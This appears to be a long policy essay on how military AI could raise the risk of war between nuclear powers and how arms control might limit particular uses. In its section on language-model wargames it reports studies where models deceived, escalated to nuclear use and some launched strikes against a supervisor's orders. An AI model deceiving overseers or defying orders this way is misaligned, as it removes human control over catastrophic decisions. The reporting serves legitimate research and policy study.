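Leaders feel pressure to act quickly mainly because of what they expect to lose by waiting. Stokes gives the example of AI that improves one side's command networks and its attacks on the other side's. If the other side's leaders think they may soon be unable to send orders, they have a reason to send them early. This danger is greatest during a conventional war, because the same radars and communication links often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A commander whose software proposes hundreds of targets an hour might destroy a radar to protect aircraft, and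 the enemy's leaders might have minutes to judge whether this was the start of an attack on their nuclear forces.

### Accidents between autonomous systems

A war could also begin by mistake. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) imagine an armed autonomous system on a tense border that misinterprets warning shots as an attack and returns fire. The other side sees only that a machine has shot at its soldiers. It assumes that somebody ordered this and retaliates, and the fighting spreads.

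The initial mistake is plausible because AI often performs much worse in conditions that differ from its training data, even when the difference would seem trivial to a person. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics or in East Asia. Armies can't collect much data on a war with a major power before they fight one. Leaders may also send uncrewed vessels to places where they would hesitate to risk a crew, which would make dangerous encounters more frequent.

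A government would probably not go to war over such an incident. In 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, but the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy. Governments should find it easier to overlook the loss of a machine. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

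These cases are reassuring about single incidents in peacetime, but less so about a crisis in which hundreds of machines on each side react to one another. Several clashes in an hour would look much more deliberate than one.

### Corrupted information

AI can mislead a government through its own errors or someone else's deception. Officials could repeat a false report in their summaries, and a leader could then conclude that an attack is coming. Qi lists biased algorithms, flawed training data, cyberattacks and deepfakes as possible causes. Fake audio and video could also inflame public opinion when two countries are already suspicious of each other.

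Governments have always received false reports, and most do no harm because officials compare them with other sources. This check can fail if the sources all rely on the same AI program and repeat its mistakes, because the leader will then see what looks like strong agreement. Qi gives a reason to expect this, writing that AI is becoming "embedded" at many points in complex systems of people and machines, so a promise to keep it from controlling the launch of nuclear weapons covers only a small part of the problem.

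The US military nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship because a chatbot had falsely identified nuclear components on it. A military could likewise act on a false alarm from a nuclear warning system, and such alarms predate AI.

### A sudden shift in military advantage

A government that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now. Stokes thinks the overall military balance is perhaps the most likely way for AI to create strategic risk between the United States and China, although it is difficult to measure. Many of the early gains from AI will come in routine work such as maintenance, logistics and training, which lets an army get more from its budget. Qi argues that each country treats the other's new systems as pressure to spend more, and that both may "win the race but lose security".

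Gradual gains in AI give a rival time to catch up, so the rival has little reason to attack at once. Writers who expect AI to surpass humans at most tasks fear a more abrupt change. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". It might also try sabotage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. The threat is meant to prevent war and might work, but carrying it out could start one.

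There is reason to doubt that AI would shift military power suddenly. Fearon notes that even a brilliant weapon design still has to pass through factories, budgets and thousands of decisions inside an army. He adds that economic and conventional superiority gives a country less advantage against a nuclear power than it did against rivals before 1945. He compares past wars to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea is tiny beside the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A country with a secure second strike therefore has little reason to attack a rival that is pulling ahead. It has much more reason to attack if it doubts that its second strike will stay secure, so the danger of such an attack depends heavily on the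 fear that AI will expose nuclear forces.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

No government has handled a nuclear crisis with AI advisers, so researchers use games to study how such advisers might behave. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run imaginary countries. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, mount cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and the researchers measured how far these actions escalated the conflict. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, escalation rose by a statistically significant amount at the start for all five models, and some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers.

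Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations to test 12 later models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, for catastrophic actions and deception. They found both, although they had not instructed the models to behave that way. Some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer contests for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

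At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games included threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they belonged to.

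The design probably inflated some of these results. To imitate the confusion of war, the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and this happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule changed GPT-5.2's choice, which had been a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the totals count these accidents as the model's behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the figures for all-out war, although GPT-5.2 did choose the tactical strikes.

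The instructions also encouraged boldness. Some scenarios told the aggressor that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited those words to explain why it was escalating. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, published an account of two games in which two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute set their own goals. In the first game they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. Two games are far too few to establish a rate of escalation, but they suggest that the goals in the instructions matter a great deal.

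For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios instead of running a long game, which gave them a much larger sample. They varied the country and the wording, and put every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear force far more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

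The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear doctrines.

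Even the language of the question can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a country that could win the game outright by launching nuclear weapons at an opponent that had none. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

### What a game can show about governments

These experiments give good evidence about software that a government might consult. An official who asks a model once and is advised to threaten nuclear force may not know that the model could answer differently if asked again. A model that seems cautious in ordinary tests may behave differently when a question includes a deadline, as questions in a real crisis often would. Since people defer to automated advice even when it is random, such answers could influence a decision that a human formally makes.

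The experiments give much weaker evidence about governments themselves, because a model loses nothing in an imaginary war and has no generals who object, no allies to consult and no voters. The results also depend on the options offered. Jensen and colleagues did not include private signals or a request for more information, and when they let models reject the listed options in a small check, the models did so in 19 per cent of the answers about escalation. They also had no human answers for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

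Payne considers two explanations for his models' readiness to use nuclear weapons, though his games cannot show which is right. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since the world has had only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons and every crisis between major powers in that time has ended without their use.

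These games also cannot give the probability of a real war. They are more useful for finding dangers that planners have overlooked. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, by Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, describes a crisis simulation that RAND built for this purpose. The team designed it to flag strategies that carry a higher risk of escalation than intuition suggests, not to identify good ones.

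### How AI could make war less likely

Some of the same technology could make leaders less inclined to fight. Software that compares data from many sensors could expose a false alarm, or show that a rival's troops are on an exercise rather than preparing to invade. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that very capable systems could help leaders explore where they can contain escalation and where it tends to get out of control, since overconfidence in simple models of war has caused many disasters. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, expects mature AI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding. She sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty about what rivals' AI can do, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage, by contrast, argues that haste leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

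AI could also make retaliation more certain. It can plan unpredictable patrol routes for launchers, control convincing decoys and look for intruders in a command network. A government that trusts its forces to survive an attack can wait before responding to a warning. Automating retaliation could also strengthen deterrence, but this is more troubling because people would have less chance to stop a mistake. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which Payne cites, suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because people have less chance to back down.

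Finally, AI could make attacks look less promising. Fearon expects it to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can detect them. He also thinks that fear of hacking could slightly discourage war. A commander who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, and a disarming strike would be the most complicated of all. This discourages war only if both sides have the same doubts. If one country can secure its own networks and disable its rival's, it has more reason to attack.

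The argument that AI could make war between nuclear powers less likely is strongest for tools that protect a country's own forces, because a rival loses little when these tools work unless it had hoped to strike first. The argument is weaker for tools that watch the other side, such as satellites, because they could also guide an attack.

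## The case for and against limits on particular AI capabilities

A capability-specific restraint stops one dangerous use of AI without limiting the useful ones. To write one, governments must decide which function it covers, in what setting or against what target, at which stage, and between which parties.

Suppose two rival navies agree that neither will let software open fire from an uncrewed ship in peacetime. The function is the decision to fire, the setting is an uncrewed ship in peacetime, the stage is use, and the parties are the two navies. They could change any of these separately, for example by inviting a third navy or agreeing not to test such software.

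*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre's later version of the paper that compared AI to electricity, sorts past agreements by the stage at which they apply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the technology behind a weapon. The landmine treaty doesn't restrict the technology but forbids states to make or stockpile the weapon. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, capped weapon numbers. Other agreements govern only use in war. A limit on use lets both navies keep their ships and software, but either could quickly break it by changing a setting. A limit on testing could give months of warning if the other side can see the tests, but it would also restrict more research that is harmless.

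### How it differs from other measures

Several other measures have similar aims. Applied to the same two navies, they would require different things.

| Measure | What the two navies would agree |
|---|---|
| Ban on military AI | Neither uses AI for anything |
| General principles | Both use AI responsibly and under human command |
| Confidence-building measure | Each tells the other where its uncrewed ships will sail |
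| Limit on computing power or training | Neither country trains a model above a set size |
| Behavioural arms control | No ship, crewed or uncrewed, sails within a set distance of the other navy's ships |
| Capability-specific restraint | Neither lets software open fire from an uncrewed ship in peacetime |

General principles are easy to sign because they don't require states to give up any particular system. In 2023 the United States issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) reports that almost 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2023.

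Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, as Fujimoto and Benz explain, but do not limit what either side can build or use. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, thinks governments could achieve such measures, along with hotlines, shared definitions and unilateral declarations, within about five years, and more formal arrangements in ten years or longer.

A limit on computing power restricts how capable AI can become, or who can build it, regardless of its use. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Lamberth and Scharre think such controls work best at the training stage, when the largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. A trained model needs far fewer chips to run, and copies spread through leaks and open releases. A program that only recognises trucks in photographs would probably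 fall below any threshold governments set for the largest models.

The closest comparison is behavioural arms control, which Kühn and Williams define as informal initiatives that focus on the actions, rather than the capabilities, that can lead to escalation. The rule about opening fire fits that definition, because any limit on using a capability is also a limit on behaviour, but a ban on domestic software testing would not. Kühn and Williams acknowledge that somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as responsible. The United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives, so China may suspect that the rules serve American interests.

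### The argument and its premises

The case for capability-specific restraints has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some military uses of AI make war between major powers more likely.
2. Humanitarian law and humanitarian weapons treaties do not limit those uses.
3. A ban on all military AI is unworkable.
4. Rival powers share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, such as a nuclear war that neither intended.
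5. They can define some limits clearly and check them.
6. Rival powers should therefore seek those limits.

Anyone who shares Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike can question the first premise and ask why a country should give up a real military advantage to avoid a danger that may never arise. One reason is that a rival's fear can cause a war even if the fear is mistaken. Acting early may also be easier, since armies give up weapons more readily before they rely on them. But Lamberth and Scharre add that governments hesitate to close off an option whose value they do not know. Doubt about the danger is therefore a good reason to reject limits that sacrifice a large advantage, but not those that sacrifice little.

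The second premise is slightly too strong. If the major powers accepted the Geneva text on autonomous weapons as binding, its clauses on human control would reduce the chance that a machine starts a fight by accident. But they would not cover launcher tracking, hacking or false nuclear warnings.

Few people defend a ban on all military AI, but history gives some reason to prefer complete bans to partial limits. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans, such as those on blinding lasers and poison gas, have mostly held, while rules that let armies use bombers or submarines against only some targets broke down in war. A limit on one use of AI could easily break down too. However, the successful bans covered narrow categories. States gave up poison gas, for example, but not other uses of chemistry. Governments could similarly ban one narrow AI capability entirely rather than allow a broad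 one under conditions.

The fourth premise must hold despite the rivalry between the United States and China. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, from the European think tank ECDPM, argues that neither country appears willing to give up a technological advantage for the sake of precaution. Kühn and Williams cite scholars who believe that China sees American proposals for bilateral arms control as a way to undermine its nuclear deterrent. But rivals can still want to avoid the same accident. Kühn and Williams point to the war in Ukraine, where NATO had not openly joined the fighting and Russia had not attacked NATO. The premise is sound for outcomes that both sides would regret, but much weaker for launcher tracking, because the capability that frightens one side is an advantage to the other.

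A difficulty for the fifth premise is that a government could pass an inspection and then update its software after the inspectors left. Earlier treaties dealt with a similar problem by limiting something visible that went with the forbidden function, such as the direction a radar faced. Some uses of AI, but not all, have a visible feature like this, so the premise claims only that some limits are possible.

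Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a country that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it may be worse off than with no agreement. Let *B* be a country's gain when both sides comply, and *L* its loss when it complies and the other side cheats, both measured against having no agreement. If *q* is the chance that the other side cheats, the agreement is worth having when (1 − *q*)*B* > *qL*, which means *q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

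If the loss would be nine times the gain, a country should sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below 10 per cent, but if the gain would be nine times the loss, it could accept a chance of almost 90 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the argument needs a sixth premise, that a country which keeps the limit can withstand being cheated. This is probably true of a promise not to let software fire first in peacetime, but it might not be true of a promise to stop looking for a rival's missiles.

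### Why arms control succeeds or fails

Lamberth and Scharre attribute the record of arms control to its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising states think it is. Feasibility depends on whether states can say clearly what they are giving up, whether they can follow the rule and check that others do, and how many countries have to join.

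Military value usually matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but the countries that have them keep them because no other weapon is as politically effective. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, argues that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Still, states sometimes give up weapons that are useful to them. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and shoot straight. Most states have given up this advantage, partly because their enemies could respond in kind.

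Fear of the other side's response restrains armies more than the legal form of an agreement does. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Informal arrangements have sometimes lasted, while armies broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War.

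A rule is also fragile if a country can break it by accident. The early restraint on bombing cities in the Second World War ended that way. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

New technology is also hard to regulate because rules may have to be written before anyone knows what the weapon will look like. An agreement from before the First World War banned gas released from projectiles, so Germany could argue that it broke no rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The protocol on blinding lasers avoids this problem by referring to a laser's purpose rather than its power or wavelength. A ban based on purpose would also remain applicable as software changes, but a program's purpose is harder for an observer to determine than a laser's.

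Under this framework, software that finds mobile missile launchers is a poor candidate for a limit. Its military value is very high because launchers that an attacker destroys cannot fire back. The United States has no nuclear missiles on trucks, so a mutual promise not to look for such missiles would protect only Russia and China. American negotiators would want something in return, perhaps a promise not to hunt American submarines. Only a few countries would have to agree, which helps. But the software runs in guarded buildings, on images that analysts also use for ordinary intelligence, so a rival could not tell whether anyone had switched it off.

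Uncrewed ships are a better candidate for limits, because a navy gains little from letting a machine shoot first in peacetime, and both sides would suffer if a machine did so by mistake. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous vessels behave near other ships, because other navies can observe that behaviour whatever algorithm produces it. They say an adversary probably could not observe the role of AI in nuclear command.

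The imaginary agreement between the two navies still needs a change, because a captain who sees an uncrewed ship open fire cannot tell whether software or a distant operator made the decision. The navies could agree instead that no uncrewed ship may fire first in peacetime, whoever decides. Lamberth and Scharre suggest the same approach for swarms of small armed drones. States could ban them all, since they could not tell the smart ones from the dumb ones. The broader rule restricts each navy more but is much easier to check. Accidents like the one in August 1940 could still happen, because a software fault could break the rule without anyone intending it. The navies would need an agreed way to report and explain a mistake before the other side fired back.

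### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem of definition when they limited missile defences. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, defined a system by its function of countering long-range ballistic missiles in flight, then listed the interceptors, launchers and radars that it "currently" consisted of. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. It also prohibited developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

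Large radars were difficult to limit because they can warn of an attack, which makes a country less likely to panic, but can also direct interceptors across a whole country, which the treaty was meant to prevent. The negotiators required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they would be much less useful for directing a defence. They did not try to regulate what operators did with the signals.

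The Soviet Union broke this rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), it stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and looked out over 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Soviet officials first said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989, more than four years after the first American complaints, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar, which he compared in size to an Egyptian pyramid, openly violated the treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. The rule did not prevent the violation but made it impossible to hide, and the radar took so long to build that the United States had years to object, far longer than it would have with software.

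New technology was harder for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile defence that might use weapons in space, and his officials later argued that the treaty let them develop and test systems based on physical principles unknown when it was signed. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended this broad reading, arguing in part that the treaty treated advanced technologies differently from traditional ones. Critics replied that the ban on developing space-based systems applied whatever technology they used. An agreement on AI could face the same dispute if it named a technique that engineers later replaced.

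In the 1990s the two sides also had to distinguish the defences they had limited from defences against shorter-range missiles, which they wanted to allow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* describes negotiations that ran from 1993 to 1997. The negotiators eventually allowed interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. A rival's sensors can measure these speeds and ranges during a test. It is hard to think of an equivalent number for software that recognises launchers, and AI could change considerably during four years of negotiations.

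The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted almost 30 years, partly because early defences were not worth much. The United States stopped operating its only permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1976. By 2001 American leaders thought a defence might work, and they worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea, which had never been a party to the treaty. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended in June 2002. As Lamberth and Scharre's framework would predict, it ended after missile defence became more desirable, even though nobody had found a way to evade its rule on radars.

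### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The governments were worried about nuclear missiles, but they banned conventional ones as well, because an observer can see a missile more easily than the warhead inside it. They also let each other inspect their bases. According to NATO, they destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles by the deadline in 1991. The treaty is the best evidence that rivals will sometimes give up valuable weapons, and it shows that a rule broader than the underlying concern can be easier to keep.

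The ban did not cover missiles of the same range launched from ships or aircraft, and Russia used this gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* relays the US Director of National Intelligence's 2018 explanation. Russia tested a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal if it meant to deploy the missile at sea or in the air. It also tested the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. By combining the two kinds of test, it developed a mobile missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied that the missile could fly beyond 500 kilometres.

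AI would make it easier to evade a ban on a capability by developing its parts separately. A government could train one program to find missile launchers in satellite images, supposedly to monitor an arms treaty, and another to guide missiles to moving trucks in a conventional war. It could test each one legally and connect them later. A good agreement would therefore have to address the connection between the programs, which neither test would reveal.

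The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and left the treaty in August 2019. It also complained that China, which was not a party, had built up missiles of the banned type. The right to inspect each other's sites had ended in 2001. Russia made counter-accusations, including that American armed drones were equivalent to the cruise missiles the treaty prohibited. The drafters had not settled how to distinguish a missile from a drone.

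### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

In June 1989 the heads of the American and Soviet armed forces signed a much more modest agreement, the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1989). It applied only when the two sides' forces were near each other in peacetime. It covered four activities: entering the other side's territory by accident or in an emergency, using a laser in a way that could harm people or equipment, dangerously hampering the other side's forces in an agreed "special caution area", and dangerously interfering with its command networks.

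The agreement governed how lasers were used, without limiting their number or power. A crew that intended to use a laser in a way that could harm the other side's nearby forces had to try to warn them. Anyone who believed that a laser was endangering them had to call the other side at once and ask it to stop. The other side then had to investigate and, if the danger was real, switch the laser off. An annex set out radio frequencies and standard phrases for these calls, and a joint commission was to meet at least once a year to discuss compliance.

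These rules suited a technology with many harmless uses. Armies could keep their rangefinders and guidance lasers, and a crew could detect a dangerous beam without inspecting the device that produced it. Neither side gave up much, which probably made the agreement easier to reach but also limits what we can conclude from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* quotes officials as saying that the agreement covered only unintentional acts that could lead to the use of force. It therefore did not protect against a government that wanted a confrontation.

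The clause on command networks comes closest to a limit on software. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests it as a model for preventing cyber incidents. But the clause covered only interference that could harm people or damage equipment, and only by forces near each other. Hackers on another continent who only copied data from an early-warning network would meet neither condition.

### The objection that AI is not a class of weapon

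*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the paper, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that countries compete in it through computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could find.

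They also believe a treaty would favour China, because American institutions would enforce the rules at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China ignored them. Dodge and Hochberg compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet record on nuclear arms control. China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so a rule that slowed everybody else would help it catch up. They want the United States to deny chips, software, cloud services and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to develop its own AI as quickly as possible.

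According to a note at the end of the paper, the language model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing the category-error argument, after one author developed the ideas in conversation with it. This does not affect the argument's merit.

The argument is convincing against a treaty that limits AI itself. A cap on the number of military AI systems would be meaningless, because one program can run on a thousand machines and officials could not agree on what to count. But Dodge and Hochberg say the AI plans that the United States and China published in July 2025 make this mistake, even though neither plan, as they describe it, proposed a cap. They describe the American government as committed to winning a race, and the Chinese proposals as calling for international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks.

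The category-error argument does not apply to most limits on use. Lamberth and Scharre also treat AI as a general-purpose technology but draw a different conclusion. Industrial states regulated submarines and poison gas without trying to control engines or chemistry. When those rules failed, it was because of how the weapons worked in war, not because they were hard to define. The 1989 agreement on lasers likewise did not depend on counting anything. A rule that no uncrewed ship may fire first would not require a definition of AI.

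The claim that limits favour the side that is behind applies to some limits on use but not others. A cap on model size would slow the leader, but a ban on machines that fire first in peacetime would not slow American research, and both sides would give up the same thing. A ban on launcher tracking would not protect any American missiles, so Dodge and Hochberg would have good reason to oppose it unless the United States got something in return.

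China's attitude is also less simple than they suggest. They write that China strongly favors international arms control on AI, whereas Kühn and Williams describe a government that joins multilateral agreements but resists bilateral limits on particular weapons. Both can be right, because a broad framework restricts China little. China's enthusiasm for such frameworks is therefore poor evidence that it would welcome, or plan to exploit, a narrow limit that the United States could verify.

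The objection about cheating also applies to limits on use, and is sometimes stronger there, because a forbidden use of permitted software may leave no trace. Dodge and Hochberg have reason to distrust written promises, as Krasnoyarsk and the Russian cruise missile show, but the United States detected both violations and got the Krasnoyarsk radar dismantled. They say that verification is impossible with AI, which may be true of a program that searches satellite images but is not true of a ship that opens fire in view of another navy. The danger from cheating also depends on what the honest side loses, and a navy that kept the rule about firing first would still have its guns and its right to defend itself.

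Their alternative would not remove the strategic risk. They want the United States to keep "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at each level to which a conflict might escalate. A nuclear power that believed its rival had achieved this might well doubt its own ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States can also deny technology and negotiate limits at the same time. Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, including the years in which the United States negotiated the ABM and INF treaties. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they complain that smugglers and cloud services already get round export controls. If the American lead is temporary, the United States can ask for more in a negotiation now than after China catches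 up.

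## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and major operations

In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed, at least in words, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers have made similar promises since 2022, and no other restraint on a particular military use of AI has gone as far. But the wording, which governments have changed several times, determines how much of the work they could hand over to software.

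### The wording from 2022 to 2025

Britain, France and the United States made the fullest promise in July 2022, in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Su and colleagues quote its commitment to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. This covers work done before an order, such as judging whether a radar has really detected missiles, as well as sending the order and launching. Another clause calls for procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis.

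In October 2022 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise for the United States alone. It used the phrase human "in the loop", meaning that a machine cannot finish a task unless a person takes part.

The United States then tried to get more countries to accept the 2022 wording by including it in a February 2023 draft of its declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It removed the wording before the declaration's international launch in November. According to Su and colleagues, consultations with allies had suggested that AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion". The declaration, which 58 states had endorsed a year later, therefore contains no specific promise about nuclear weapons.

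The same wording appeared in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including four with nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse it.

Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and stressed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Su and colleagues quote these words from the Chinese foreign ministry's account, so China has publicly committed itself to them. This commitment is narrower than the Seoul text because it covers only the decision, not the actions that inform it or carry it out. China may have wanted the narrower promise. It may also have had other reasons for staying out of the Seoul document, which dealt with many subjects besides nuclear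 weapons. American officials had urged Russia to make a similar commitment, with little success.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Most members supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution can achieve little without the nuclear powers' cooperation, because only they have nuclear command systems to change.

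### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
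- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The three descriptions are not equivalent. The first rules out military decisions made with no human involved, so a drone's software could not pick out a truck and fire at it without human approval. The other two would allow this unless the shot counted as a "major" action, and nobody has explained what "major" means.

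The last description is especially easy to satisfy. President Trump ordered the February 2026 attack on Iran, so a human was involved in launching it, regardless of how many of its targets came from software. The strike on the Minab school therefore would not have broken the rule.

In Reuters's account of the interview, Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack would be a major operation in any ordinary sense, so the understanding overlaps with the 2024 statement. The understanding also covers conventional operations, but its requirement is weaker, because a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it.

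Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. More than a week after the meeting, neither had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them.

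Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at that summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Xi's remarks are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it, because they could just as well express a worry that advanced AI might escape its makers' control.

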